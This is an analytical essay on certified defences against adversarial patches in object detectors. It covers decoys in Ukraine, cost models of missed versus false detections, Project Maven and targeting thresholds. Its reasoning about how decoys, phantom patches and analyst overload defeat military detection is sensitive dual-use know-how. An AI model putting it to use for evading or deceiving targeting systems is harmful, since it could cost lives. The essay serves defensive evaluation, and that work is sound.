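The guarantee is still useful for a real tank parked among nine inflatable decoys. The decoys appear in the image with or without an adversarial patch, so they belong to the clean image x. If the procedure certifies the real tank against any single patch covering 1% of the image, no such patch can hide it. An enemy who goes beyond the threat model, for example by covering the whole tank with netting, may still hide it. Even within the threat model, ObjectSeeker may output ten "tank" boxes, and the guarantee doesn't help anyone tell which one contains the real tank. At T = 0, a box around a neighboring decoy also counts as a detection of the real tank if it overlaps the tank in the image.

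Test results can also count a decoy as a real object. Certified recall depends on which objects annotators mark in the test images, and an annotator who mistakes an inflatable tank for a real one will mark it. If the proof succeeds for that object, it guarantees that no allowed patch can hide the decoy.

### Why no detector can rule out a perfect copy

Let x₀ be a photograph of an empty field, and let x₁ be the photograph the same camera would take if a real tank stood there. Suppose the two images differ only inside a region r that the threat model allows. The attacker may set the pixels in r to anything, including their values in x₁, so x₁ belongs to A(x₀), the set of images the attacker can produce from x₀.

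Now take any detector F that uses only the pixels. Its output on x₁ is the same whether the tank is real or the attacker has copied it, which leaves two possibilities:

- If F reports a tank, the attacker can make it report one in an empty field, so the no-phantom guarantee fails for x₀.
- If F doesn't report a tank, it misses a real one in an image without a patch.

The proof holds for any detector, whatever its design, size or training data, and for a person who sees only the image. It doesn't rely on the detection guarantee, because a detector can't both rule out the phantom and find the tank in an ordinary photograph.

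Alerts don't resolve the conflict. If F raised an alert on x₁, it would report no phantom, but it would also raise an alert whenever a real tank stood in that spot with no attack. Xiang and Mittal's certification rule excludes this solution because it covers only objects that their system detects in the clean image.

Real decoys are never exact copies, because their makers work with paint and plywood and can't set each pixel. Xiang and colleagues note that they did not model physical limits such as lighting and the colors a printer can produce, which makes their certificates more conservative than physical attacks require. A narrower threat model might therefore allow a no-phantom guarantee against, say, flat prints. But no two photographs of the same tank are identical, so a detector has to classify a range of images as tanks, and a decoy only has to produce an image within that range.

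The proof therefore has a graded version. Consider all the images that a given camera might record of real tanks and all those it might record of decoys. For any set of images, compare the probability that a real tank's image falls in the set with the probability that a decoy's image does. Let d be the largest possible difference between the two, which statisticians call the total variation distance. It is 0 if the two kinds of image are indistinguishable and 1 if they never overlap. The images that F labels "tank" form one such set, so

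share of decoys reported as tanks ≥ share of real tanks found − d

If d is 0.2, a detector that finds 95% of real tanks must also report at least 75% of the decoys. Better software can bring a detector closer to this limit but not past it. Raising d requires different data, such as sharper images or readings from another sensor.

### How many objects the limit affects

Xiang and colleagues found that 9.7% of the objects in VOC and 47.2% of those in COCO are smaller than a patch covering 1% of the image. A patch that can completely cover one of these objects can also hold a complete copy of it.

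A detector that met the no-phantom guarantee on every background would have to ignore these small objects. Its recall could then be at most about 90% on VOC and 53% on COCO. Xiang and colleagues tested ObjectSeeker on COCO at 60% recall, which is above that limit. For a square patch, the true limits would be somewhat higher, because the counts compare areas and so include some long, thin objects that don't fit inside the square. For the same reason, the PatchDEMUX veto described earlier can't exclude small phantoms without deleting correct boxes around small objects.

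Whether a certificate covers a decoy depends on how close the camera is. A tank is roughly 7 metres long and 3.5 metres wide. In an aerial image that covers 200 × 150 metres of ground, it takes up about 0.08% of the pixels, and a square patch covering 1% of the image could hold eight copies of it. If the drone descends until the image covers only 20 × 15 metres, the tank takes up 8% of the pixels. A certificate against 1% patches does not cover a decoy that large, so it neither rules out the decoy nor conflicts with detecting real tanks.

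### What a designer could still prove

The proof doesn't rule out a guarantee that no phantom appears away from the patch, meaning that every box the attacker adds must overlap the region r. A real tank elsewhere in the field would change pixels outside r, so the attacker can't reproduce its image. With this guarantee, an operator who investigated a false box would find something at that location, even if it was only a poster. DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker don't provide this guarantee, but the certified filters described earlier come close to it for large boxes.

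A designer might also try to prove that no phantom is much larger than the patch. Such a proof is possible for some scenes but not all. Suppose a shipping container stands on a road, and the attacker places a picture of a truck's cab in front of it. The result can match a photograph of a real truck, even though the patch covers only the cab. Certifying a scene would therefore require checking its background for objects that a small addition could complete.

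It might also be possible to prove a limit on the number of phantoms a patch can add. In the aerial image above, that limit couldn't be below eight additional tanks, because the patch has room for eight copies. A limit not far above eight would still rule out one poster filling the whole map with tanks. But it wouldn't stop a single decoy, because the attacker needs only one false box.

### Patches, decoys and the cases in between

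The formula for attacked images represents both a patch and a decoy as a region whose pixels the attacker has chosen, but the two fool the detector in different ways. A phantom-object patch exploits a quirk of the model, often with a pattern that looks nothing like the target to a person, while a decoy has the visible features that the detector is supposed to look for.

One practical test is to show the same image, at the same resolution, to a person who knows the target well. If the person sees no tank, the detector has made an avoidable mistake, which a better model or a filter might correct. If the person also sees a tank, the image may not contain enough information to correct the mistake.

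Patches can be more conspicuous than good decoys. *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery* (Van Etten, 2022) tested patches meant to hide buses, cars, trucks and vans in aerial images, and found that the patches were on average 24% more detectable than the vehicles. A filter can use that difference to find patches, but it has much less evidence for identifying a decoy that looks like an ordinary tank. A filter that removed everything resembling a tank would also remove the real ones.

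Painted aircraft show that the result of the test can change with resolution. Russia has painted silhouettes of fighters and bombers on the concrete of its air bases. The Defense Post cites a British intelligence update from April 2024 that identified a painted Su-30 fighter at an airfield in occupied Crimea and similar paintings at at least 12 other bases. According to The Aviationist's *Russian Helicopters Land On Painted Decoy Fighter Silhouettes Undermining Deception Attempt* (2024), the paintings are meant to fool Ukrainian drones that use basic cameras to recognize aircraft shapes. The British update also noted that Russian helicopters regularly land on the paintings, which reveals that they are fake.

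A painted silhouette can work as a decoy in a blurred image, where it can pass for an aircraft. Payne (2023) points out in *Tu-95 Decoys Are Being Painted On Russian Air Base’s Apron* that even commercial satellite images of limited resolution are sharp enough to expose the paint. If a detector still reports an aircraft in such an image, the detector is at fault.

Even people who study a video closely may disagree about whether it shows a real target or a decoy. In March 2026, the Israeli military published footage of a strike on what it described as an Iranian Mi-17 helicopter. NDTV's *Did Israel Bomb A Helicopter Painting?* reports that some viewers thought the helicopter was a painting, while others thought the movement of the smoke suggested it was real. SEE Check's *Image of Painted Iranian Aircraft Strike Was Created Using AI* found no official confirmation that it was a decoy.

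A life-size photograph of a person on a billboard is also close to a decoy. The pixels inside the box may match those of a real person, so a classifier that sees only the crop has little chance of rejecting it. The surroundings can show that it is a photograph, because pedestrians don't usually stand inside a frame four metres above the road. Xiang and Mittal's argument that a patch has no defined label is hard to accept in this case, because most people would agree that the correct label is "billboard".

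Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020) found in *Phantom of the ADAS* that two commercial driver-assistance systems, the Tesla Model X and the Mobileye 630, treated depthless objects, such as projected images, as real even if they appeared for only a few milliseconds. One version of the attack embedded phantom road signs in an advertisement. A person who saw only the frame with the sign might also think it was real, but someone watching the whole scene would probably notice that it was part of an advertisement and vanished at once. The phantom therefore resembles a decoy in a single frame, but a system that compares frames could reject it.

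The opposite case is a real vehicle that people recognize but a model may not. UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026) describes Russian trucks with zebra stripes, a pattern unlikely to appear in a model's training data. The stripes are a way of hiding the truck, but they cover far more of it than the patches in the certified tests do. More training images could plausibly solve this, because the truck's shape is still visible.

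### What decoys have achieved in Ukraine

Both armies in Ukraine use many decoys. BBC's *Inflatable tanks and flat-pack guns* describes full-scale models of almost everything at the front, from grenade launchers to tanks, and reports that for some types of weapon, at least half of those in Ukraine are fake. According to Euromaidan Press (2026), some Ukrainian units build crude decoys from junk, small workshops make others, and foreign firms sell some of the most convincing inflatable ones. Euromaidan Press (2025), citing *The Times*, reported that Britain has sent flat-packed copies of tanks and air defense systems.

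The best-known figures on decoys come from people with an interest in the outcome. A volunteer who makes plywood copies of the M777 howitzer gave the BBC his own count of the attacks on one of them. Ukrinform's *Ukrainian forces using dummy HIMARS to lure Russian missiles* reports that an unnamed Ukrainian official told *The Washington Post* about cruise missiles fired at wooden copies of the HIMARS rocket launcher. Euromaidan Press' *Masters of illusion* (2024) gives a price for the missiles. The Kyiv Post relied on a Czech blogger for its account of a strike on an inflatable M270 launcher.

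| Decoy | Munitions reportedly spent | Price per munition | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One plywood M777, costing $500–600 | At least 14 Lancet drones | About $35,000 | BBC |
| Several wooden HIMARS | At least 10 Kalibr cruise missiles | $6.5 million | Ukrinform, Euromaidan Press |
| One inflatable M270 | One Iskander-M missile | $3 million | Kyiv Post |

If the volunteer's count is right, Russia spent about $490,000 attacking a decoy that cost at most $600, excluding repairs. The NZ Herald reports a similar cost for another manufacturer's decoy M777, about £800, compared with £3 million for the real gun. But nobody publishes the number of decoys that the enemy recognized and ignored, so we can't tell from these cases how often decoys work.

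Russian claims about Patriot air defense systems provide a partial check. Trevor Alexander and Christopher Burlison, two US air defense officers, write for the Modern War Institute that Russia had claimed hits on at least five Patriot systems by May 2025 and on as many as five more later that year. Ukraine had received only seven batteries by October 2025 and was still using Patriots to intercept missiles. Some of those claims must therefore be false, although decoys are only one possible explanation.

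The Modern War Institute article describes Ukraine's Patriot decoys as "medium fidelity", which is good enough to work because Russian drones often transmit only low-resolution video. Poor video keeps d low in the graded limit. In January 2026, a Russian drone struck a fake F-16 about 200 km behind the front. According to Trench Art's *There Are A Bunch Of Fake F-16s Sitting Around In Ukraine* (2026), the aircraft's appearance in the drone's own video revealed that it was fake.

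These cases mostly involve people misreading images, so they are only indirect evidence about automatic detectors. In June 2025, the Institute for the Study of War (2025) judged that drones with machine vision could lock onto a target but could not yet distinguish targets on their own. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* is more optimistic, crediting AI software with countering decoys and camouflage that can deceive the human eye. That claim is hard to assess because no published test appears to have measured how often a military detector reports a decoy as a real vehicle.

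A detector can pick up details that a tired operator misses, provided that the image contains them. CSIS also reports that the range of target recognition has grown from 300 metres to an average of 1 km in combat, and to 2 km in the best conditions. But the image shows less detail at longer range. With a 60-degree lens and an image 1,920 pixels wide, a 7-metre tank is about 39 pixels long at 300 metres, 12 at 1 km and 6 at 2 km. A zoom lens can restore the detail but narrows the view. Without zoom, a plywood seam that is visible at 300 metres may be far too small to see at 2 km.

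### Heat, radar, movement and context

Additional sensors can distinguish a plywood or fabric decoy from a real vehicle. Business Insider's *Inflatable tanks are being used on battlefields in Ukraine* explains that real tanks emit heat and radar signals that are hard to imitate. Payne similarly says that radar satellites would expose painted bombers, since paint on concrete doesn't reflect radio waves as an aircraft does.

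The same limit applies if x₀ and x₁ stand for the combined readings of every sensor instead of camera images. An attacker who can reproduce all the readings of a real tank will fool any detector. A guarantee against decoys would therefore require the assumption that at least one reading is beyond the attacker's control. For example, if the radar return from a steel hull were impossible to fake, a system could reject all visual decoys by deleting every tank box without that return.

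Decoy makers have worked to undermine such assumptions. Finabel (2025), an organization of European land forces, writes that a convincing decoy must copy the real equipment's visual, thermal, electromagnetic and radar signatures. The NZ Herald reports that the latest fake HIMARS contain real sources of heat and radar signals. One Russian firm sells decoys that imitate engine heat or soldiers' radio traffic, according to the BBC, and volunteers in Novosibirsk wrap heating wire around uniformed dummies. Forces News mentions smoke machines, which would produce fake exhaust fumes, as a possible next step.

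Radar alone isn't reliable either. The Ukrainian military told the BBC that about half the drones in recent Russian attacks were imitations, some of them crude plywood models that look the same on radar as an armed Shahed drone. A camera might work better in this case, if it could get close enough in time.

Each added signal makes the decoy more expensive. Business Insider puts the price of a small radar emitter at up to $30,000, about 50 times the cost of the plywood howitzer. At that price, the decoy costs almost as much as the Lancet drone sent to destroy it, though still far less than a $3 million missile. Extra sensors can therefore be worthwhile even if the enemy can fool them, because the enemy can afford fewer convincing decoys.

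Requiring a second sensor to agree also creates new ways to miss real vehicles. Suppose a camera system finds 95% of real tanks and wrongly reports 75% of decoys, while a thermal sensor registers a warm engine in 80% of the real tanks and 20% of the decoys. If the two sensors err independently and the system requires both to agree, it reports 15% of the decoys but only 76% of the real tanks. If the enemy then adds heaters so that 80% of the decoys are warm, the system reports 60% of them and still misses 24% of the real tanks. A crew can also hide a real tank from the system by letting its engine cool.

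An additional sensor also helps only if the software uses its data. Tesla's Model X had radar and ultrasonic sensors when Nassi and colleagues tested it, but it still treated depthless phantoms as real objects. A manufacturer has reason to let the camera override the other sensors, since the car might otherwise ignore a pedestrian the radar missed.

Checking for movement and viewing a target from more angles work best against unattended or flat decoys. A painted aircraft loses its shape when a drone sees it from a low angle, but a full-scale inflatable tank looks plausible from every side. A vehicle that never moves starts to look suspicious after a few days, so Ukrainian Patriot crews stay near their decoys and reposition the fake radar and launchers, which the Modern War Institute article calls developing a "pattern of life". They also attend to the decoys after a strike, so the enemy may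 believe it hit something valuable.

Troops can also fake the context around a decoy. The BBC describes decoy positions with wheel ruts, ammunition crates and toilets. In one brigade, a visiting commander saw the fake howitzers and asked who had ordered the artillery there. Troops may also fire a real mortar, remove it quickly and leave a decoy in its place. A drone that observed the shot would have real evidence of a weapon at that spot, but the weapon would be gone.

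Closer inspection often exposes a decoy, but it takes time. The Modern War Institute article opens with an account of a strike on an apparent Patriot radar, after which Russian bloggers noticed a generator of the wrong type and interceptors that seemed to be made of wood. By then, the real unit had had time to fire or move. A decoy can therefore help a defender even if a careful analyst would recognize it within an hour.

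### Would a "decoy" class solve the problem?

Developers could train the detector on pictures of decoys and give them a separate label. This would help wherever decoys look different from real vehicles. A model could learn to recognize the wrinkles of an inflatable hull or a drainpipe used as a gun barrel, and it might do so more consistently than a person.

But training can't raise d, because it doesn't change what the camera records. If a real howitzer and a decoy produce the same image, the model's output must be the same for both. With equal numbers of each, the best estimate is a 50% chance that the howitzer is real.

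If a model is tested on 100 real guns and 100 decoys, and it correctly labels 80 of the decoys but also labels 10 of the real guns "decoy", it reports 110 guns, of which 90 (82%) are real. If the manufacturers then improve their decoys until the model recognizes only 30 of them, it reports 160 guns and the real share falls to 56%, so a test score from before the improvement would no longer apply.

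Military training data are also scarce. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026) uses a dataset with 24 training images for each of 15 types of military vehicle. Its images of camouflaged vehicles come from public websites and cover only seven types. Most are close-ups in which the vehicle is plainly visible, so the main difficulty is telling similar types apart, such as tanks and self-propelled guns, which both have tracks, a turret and a barrel. A good decoy is likely to resemble the vehicle it copies more closely than one type of tank resembles another.

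A developer could photograph friendly decoys in large numbers, but enemy decoys are harder to label because someone has to know which objects in the drone footage were fake. That may become clear only after a strike, if at all. A mistaken label would train the model to associate a decoy's features with real vehicles, or the reverse. CSIS notes that recognition models need continuous updates with real-world data as adversaries change their methods, and each new decoy design would need its own labeled images.

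Some decoys also contain so much real equipment that it is unclear how to label them. Ukrainian crews build fake Patriots partly from broken ones. An F-16 that can't fly, like the one President Zelenskyy appeared with in August 2024, could serve as a decoy with the exact shape and surface of a working fighter. Kyiv Post's *Russia Fits Fake Missiles on Shahed Drones to Mislead Ukrainian Defenses* describes real attack drones that carry mock air-to-air missiles. Labeling the whole drone a "decoy" would be a dangerous mistake because only the missile is fake.

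The new "decoy" label would also give attackers another way to hide a real vehicle. An enemy could paint false seams on a working tank or park it beside the wrong type of generator so that the detector labels it a decoy. A patch on the tank might have the same effect. As with the "bench" boxes discussed earlier, DetectorGuard's proof would count a "decoy" box on a real tank as a detection, and ObjectSeeker's would guarantee a "tank" box but not rule out a "decoy" box beside it.

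## Which guarantee matters more for surveillance?

For surveillance, the detection guarantee usually matters more, because an analyst can reject a false box but has no reason to look where the detector found nothing. This holds only as long as analysts can check every box. When there are too many to check, phantoms cause misses too, because they take up time analysts would have spent on real vehicles.

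### What each error costs

One way to compare the two kinds of error is to estimate their average cost:

expected cost per image = p × m × C_miss + (1 − p) × f × C_false

- p is the chance that an image contains a target.
- m is the miss rate, the share of targets that the detector fails to find (1 − recall).
- C_miss is the cost of missing a target.
- f is the chance of a false detection in an image without a target.
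- C_false is the cost of a false detection.

The formula assumes at most one target or one false box per image. A hiding attack raises m, and a detection guarantee limits how far a patch can raise it. A phantom-object attack raises f, which a no-phantom guarantee would limit in the same way.

Suppose an analyst needs ten seconds to reject a false box, while a missed vehicle requires an extra five-hour drone flight to find later. A miss then takes as much time as 1,800 false boxes. If only 1% of images contain a target, there are 99 empty images for each one with a target, which gives false detections more weight. Even so, raising f by one percentage point adds only 5.5% as much time as raising m by one point.

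The harm from an attack is simpler to count per patch. Hiding one vehicle adds C_miss and creating one phantom adds C_false, so in this example the enemy would need 1,800 phantoms to do as much harm as one hidden vehicle. The ratio shrinks if analysts accept some of the phantoms as real, because C_false then includes the consequences, such as a wasted flight or, in the worst case, a strike.

### Searching more images than people can view

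The best-documented military example is Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to find objects in drone video. Bateman and Manson (2026), in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, illustrate the problem behind it with a case in which five people watched drone feeds all day and still missed a lot.

Satellites produce even more material. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an executive at the satellite company Maxar estimated in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its images. At that rate, keeping up by eye would take about 31,000 analysts working every day.

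Computer-vision models therefore search the images first. Maven Smart System, the program's main software platform, marks each potential target with a yellow box, and analysts review the labels. Using a detector to direct a person's attention is called cueing. In *Defense Intelligence Enterprise Posture*, Bredenkamp (2026), who directs the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), told Congress that the agency's analysts use automatic detection to triage imagery. She expects the agency's data volume to more than triple by fiscal year 2032.

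Analysts also compare images of the same place over time. *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence* describes how models help analysts infer activity and track changes at specific locations.

Repeated passes make hiding harder. If a detector misses 20% of vehicles and its errors on different passes are independent, it misses 4% after two passes and under 1% after three. A patch on a vehicle's roof may appear in every pass, so the errors won't be fully independent, but the patch still has to work each time, from new angles and in different light. A phantom needs to work only once if analysts follow up every box, as with traffic signs that a car remembers. Ordinary false detections also add up. If an empty location has a 1% chance of producing a false box on each pass, about 3% of empty locations will have produced one after three passes.

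### 10,000 tiles and 100 vehicles

Suppose a drone photographs 100 square kilometres, and software divides the images into 10,000 tiles, each covering 100 × 100 metres. One hundred tiles contain a vehicle. The detector has a recall of 80% and reports a false vehicle on 1% of the 9,900 empty tiles. It therefore outputs 80 true boxes and 99 false ones, so 45% of the boxes are right. If the enemy adds 200 successful phantoms, the share of correct boxes falls to 21%, while recall stays at 80%.

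The example may help explain two early reports about Maven that seem to conflict. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* cites an accuracy of about 80% a week after combat trials began. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Katrina Manson's book on Maven, writes that more than half of the early detections were incorrect. Both would be true of the example's detector if "accuracy" meant the share of vehicles found. But the term has several meanings, and the two figures may come from different tests.

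A later figure is worse than the one in the example. The Economist's *Point, click, destroy* (2026) reports that long after its deployment in Ukraine, Maven still produced ten incorrect detections per square kilometre. At that rate, the 100 square kilometres would contain 1,000 false boxes, and only 7% of all boxes would be correct. Adding 200 phantoms would lower this to 6%. Phantoms reduce precision less when ordinary errors are this common, but analysts are then more likely to be overloaded already.

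Official figures from 2025 and 2026 cover scale and speed instead of accuracy. In *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*, Whitworth (2025), then NGA's director, said that the agency received "millions of detects" a day and that its part of Maven had 20,000 active users. In *National Security Space Programs*, Markham (2026), NGA's deputy director, said that it had over 30,000 by March 2026 and that military commands reported finding objects of interest up to 80% faster in some cases. Defense Daily's *Maven Speeding Ability To Comb Through Imagery, NGA’s Whitworth Says* reports that computer vision helped analysts sort through 40% more imagery in a year.

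These gains are useful, but we cannot apply the cost formula to Maven without a miss rate and a false-detection rate. Shabibi (2026) argues in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* that there is no evidence Maven made targeting more accurate.

### Why a miss is usually worse

In the tile example without phantoms, an analyst who spends ten seconds on each box can check all 179 in half an hour. Looking at the 9,821 tiles without a box would take another 27 hours, so nobody does it. The analyst will reject most of the 99 false boxes but won't find the 20 missed vehicles. If hiding patches remove 40 more vehicles from the output, the analyst has fewer boxes to check and no sign that anything is wrong.

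People are also an unreliable backup for a detector. Kraus describes a raid where a Maven algorithm detected someone hiding in the bushes whom the human screeners had all missed. Shabibi reports that in a 2019 raid in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed. US forces attacked it, killing two men. The survivor said all three were farm workers on their way home. The detector had found a real vehicle, but its bounding box couldn't show who was inside.

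Cueing also makes some weaknesses of the certificates less important. A box that covers only part of a truck, or labels it a bus, still leads the analyst to the right place. Even a box around the whole tile narrows the search from 100 square kilometres to one hectare. A DetectorGuard alert does the same if someone looks at the tile. The low standard of T = 0 is therefore often enough for surveillance.

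### When phantoms begin to cause misses

Let K be the number of boxes that the analysts can check before the next batch of images arrives. If the detector outputs N boxes, K is smaller than N, and the analysts check the boxes in random order, they will find on average

80 × K / N

of the 80 vehicles the detector reported. The table compares the results with and without the 200 phantoms, assuming that the analysts judge every box they check correctly.

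| Boxes the analysts can check | Vehicles found without phantoms | Vehicles found with 200 phantoms |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 45 | 21 |
| 179 | 80 | 38 |
| 250 | 80 | 53 |
| 360 | 80 | 76 |
| 379 or more | 80 | 80 |

Phantoms cause additional misses only when their number exceeds the spare capacity, K − 179. One analyst who spends ten seconds per box and receives a new batch every hour can check 360 boxes per batch, so the first 181 phantoms only take up time, but the 182nd leaves one box unchecked.

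With no spare capacity, the first phantom displaces a box that has a 45% chance of being a real vehicle. C_false then rises from ten seconds of work to almost half of C_miss. A successful hiding patch still does more damage than a single phantom, and the enemy chooses which vehicle it protects. But the enemy can place a phantom patch anywhere, without access to a vehicle, and one patch might create several boxes.

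The order in which analysts check boxes also matters. They might start with the highest-confidence boxes, and an attacker can try to raise the phantoms' confidence scores. If all 200 phantoms came first, analysts with time for 250 boxes would check only 50 of the others and find about 22 vehicles instead of 53.

Real systems may have little spare capacity. NGA receives millions of boxes a day, and reviewing one million at ten seconds each would fill 347 eight-hour shifts. Whitworth said the agency uses AI to help sift through them, so an analyst may never see some boxes. He also said the Army's goal is for a unit to make 1,000 decisions an hour about choosing and dismissing targets, which leaves 3.6 seconds for each if the unit makes them one at a time.

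Maven has also allowed the military to use smaller teams. CSIS reports that in exercises in 2023 and 2024, a cell of about 20 people at the Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of an Iraq War cell of more than 2,000. But a team of 20 has fewer people to handle a sudden large increase in false boxes.

Computing power can also be a bottleneck. In Breaking Defense's *‘Success begets challenges’* (2024), Whitworth says that detections had risen sharply while computing capacity had stayed at its 2017 level, and that the system was starting to slow down. ObjectSeeker's 121 detector runs per image would add to such a load.

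### What false alarms do to attention

The table probably understates the harm from phantoms because it leaves out analyst fatigue. Norman Mackworth's experiments for the Royal Air Force in the 1940s showed that people watching for rare signals miss more of them after about half an hour. Later laboratory studies of visual search found that people also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. These results suggest that an analyst may make more mistakes when 21% of a detector's boxes are real than when 45% are, although the experiments didn't test analysts checking such boxes.

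Suppose the analyst wrongly rejects 5% of the real vehicles when there are no phantoms and 15% when there are. Phantoms would then reduce the number of vehicles found from 76 to 68, even if the analyst has time to check every box.

Maven's history shows two other ways review can fail. According to Kraus, its first users, US special operators in Somalia, found the software useless and disconnected it, although they later found some of its detections helpful. False boxes may not have been the only reason they disconnected it. But a detector's recall and any detection guarantee stop mattering once users switch it off.

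Analysts can also trust the detector too much. GZERO Media (2026) describes an Army targeter in Manson's book who was skeptical at first but ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept", with little information about why the software had flagged each object. The argument that analysts can reject false boxes fails if they accept nearly everything. In the tile example, accepting 10% of the 299 false boxes would put about 30 nonexistent vehicles on the map.

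The analyst also has to check alerts. At DetectorGuard's false-alert rates on clean COCO and VOC images (1.6% and 4.0%), 10,000 tiles would produce 160 to 400 alerts without any attack, and the analyst would have to search the whole tile for each alert. The true rate could be lower because most of the tiles contain no vehicle for the base detector to miss, but an enemy who can force alerts could raise it.

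### How a commander should read certified recall

Certified recall is the proved minimum share of objects a detector will find in a particular test set under a stated patch threat, not the chance of finding a vehicle. Suppose a defended detector finds 80 of the 100 vehicles in the tile example without patches, and 25 of those have a certificate against one allowed patch per tile. If the enemy puts such a patch in all 100 tiles, the detector will still find those 25, and possibly many more.

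Even with certified recall fixed at 25%, the result also depends on how many vehicles the enemy patches and which ones. If the enemy patches 30 vehicles at random, the detector should find about 56 of the 70 without patches and at least seven or eight of the 30 with them, or roughly 64 in total. If the enemy instead patches 30 that the detector would normally find but that have no certificate, the total could fall to 50.

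The published figures are also a poor guide to how well these defenses would work in military scenes. US Army and Navy research bodies helped fund DetectorGuard, but Xiang and Mittal tested it on everyday photographs and street scenes. Xiang and colleagues tested ObjectSeeker on the same kinds of images.

Maven's early work in Ukraine shows how much the setting can matter. According to Bateman and Manson, its algorithms weren't adapted to Ukraine, snow or tanks when Russia invaded in February 2022, so the team gathered more satellite images and retrained the algorithms.

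A military user could run the certification procedure on its own labeled images. If the procedure certified 100 of 400 vehicles, certified recall would be 25%, with a sampling error of about four percentage points either way. That margin doesn't account for a change of season, camera or terrain, so the user would have to repeat the test for new conditions.

The user should also convert the patch size into metres. In a tile showing 100 × 100 metres, a square patch covering 1% of the pixels is 10 metres wide, larger than a tank. A 2-metre patch on the tank's roof covers only 0.04% of the tile. Almost every vehicle in such images would fail certification against 1% patches at every location, including some that a 2-metre patch couldn't hide. Testing with 2-metre patches would give a more useful figure, but the guarantee wouldn't cover larger patches.

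Certified recall counts boxes in the detector's output, whether or not an analyst looks at them. If analysts can check only 179 boxes and 200 high-confidence phantoms are ranked above the 25 guaranteed detections, they may see none of the 25. A commander should therefore ask for both the certified recall and the number of boxes per square kilometre that the system outputs under attack.

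## Which guarantee matters more for targeting?

Targeting includes both strikes and missile defense, and which guarantee matters more depends on which mistake would do more harm. A no-phantom guarantee would matter more before a strike that could kill civilians, because nobody can undo a strike on the wrong object. The detection guarantee matters more to a crew defending a base against an incoming missile, because they may die if the detector misses it.

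### How sure must an attacker be?

Let P be the probability that a reported target is real. With the two costs from the surveillance model, engaging costs (1 − P) × C_false on average, and holding fire costs P × C_miss. Engaging is the cheaper choice if

P > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

Suppose a wrong strike in a town is 20 times as bad as letting a real target go. The threshold is then 20/21, or about 95%. In air defense the ratio may be reversed, since wasting an interceptor does far less harm than letting a missile hit a barracks. The threshold is then 1/21, or about 5%.

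Both ratios are illustrative. The formula assumes the decision must be made immediately, which fits a missile crew with seconds to decide, but a commander who is 90% sure about a parked truck can often take another look before deciding.

In the earlier example of a drone survey, the detector reported 80 real vehicles and 99 false ones, so a box had a 45% chance of being right. That is far above the 5% threshold but far below the 95% one. Perfect recall would hardly help the strike, because with 100 true boxes and 99 false ones, a box would still have only a 50% chance of being right. To reach 95% with 80 true boxes, the detector could report no more than four false vehicles across all 9,900 empty tiles.

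A detection guarantee can't justify a strike by itself because it doesn't limit the number of false boxes. In the same example, 200 phantom objects lowered P to 21%.

A second source of evidence can make up the difference, but it has to reject a larger share of false boxes when there are phantoms. Suppose a thermal camera confirms 95% of the real vehicles. For 95% of the confirmed boxes to be real, it can confirm at most four false boxes. That is 4.0% of the false boxes when there are no phantoms and 1.3% when there are 200 phantoms.

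### When an empty screen means safety

The detection guarantee instead helps a crew decide whether to relax when the detector reports nothing. Suppose a camera system watches for attack drones, with a 10% chance that one is approaching and a 1% false-alarm rate. If the system misses 20% of drones, the chance that one is approaching falls to about 2% when the system reports nothing, so the crew can reasonably stand down under the 5% rule.

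If a patch could hide every drone, the chance would stay at 10% even with an empty screen, and the crew would have reason to take cover or switch on another sensor. The system would have to detect at least 56% of the patched drones to bring the chance below the threshold. ObjectSeeker's certified recall against over-patches was between 10% and 23%, too low for the proof alone to show that the chance was below the threshold.

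The example uses drones because air defense units normally find missiles by radar, which a printed pattern doesn't affect. Patches matter most where the decision depends on camera images, as in some systems for shooting down small drones.

### Why a box touching the target isn't enough

An analyst who receives a badly placed box can search the area around it, but firing a weapon requires a point to aim at and a reason to believe that the object there is a lawful target.

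Suppose a weapon aims at the center of the reported box, and an aerial image covers 200 × 150 metres. An image-sized box satisfies the IoA guarantee for a tank in the corner, but its center is about 120 metres from the tank. A guarantee that IoU exceeds 0.5 would be much more useful. For a 7-metre tank parked parallel to the edge of the image, it would keep the center of the box within 3.5 metres of the tank's center, measured along the tank. ObjectSeeker's variant offers such a guarantee only against far-patches, so it doesn't cover an enemy who puts the patch on their own tank.

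The label matters just as much. As with the "bench" boxes described earlier, either defense could output a "truck" box around an ambulance without breaking its guarantee. An analyst who looked at the image could correct the label, but a weapon that attacks anything labeled "truck" might fire on the ambulance.

Even a correct label may not settle whether an attack is lawful. A detector can correctly label a person without detecting that the person is surrendering, or label a building without identifying who uses it now.

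### What false identifications have caused

The least serious result of a false detection is a wasted munition, which is what decoy makers hope for. Firing can also reveal the shooter's position, because the enemy may see the launch or detect the radar that guided it. An enemy could therefore use a phantom to make a hidden air defense battery reveal itself. The worst results are friendly fire and civilian deaths.

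The table lists five well-documented misidentifications. No known account attributes any of them to a patch.

| Incident | What was there | What the attackers believed | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| USS *Vincennes*, July 1988 | Iranian airliner | Attacking fighter | 290 |
| Patriot battery, 23 March 2003 | British Tornado jet | Anti-radar missile | 2 |
| Patriot battery, 2 April 2003 | US Navy F/A-18 jet | Ballistic missile | 1 |
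| Kabul, August 2021 | Aid worker's car | Car carrying a bomb | 10 |
| Minab, February 2026 | Primary school | Iranian military site | 156 |

In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, O'Connor (2026) reports that investigations of the *Vincennes* shootdown blamed errors by overwhelmed personnel. The ship's computer had correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing, but the crew misread the data and believed the plane was descending toward them, so better sensor data would not have helped.

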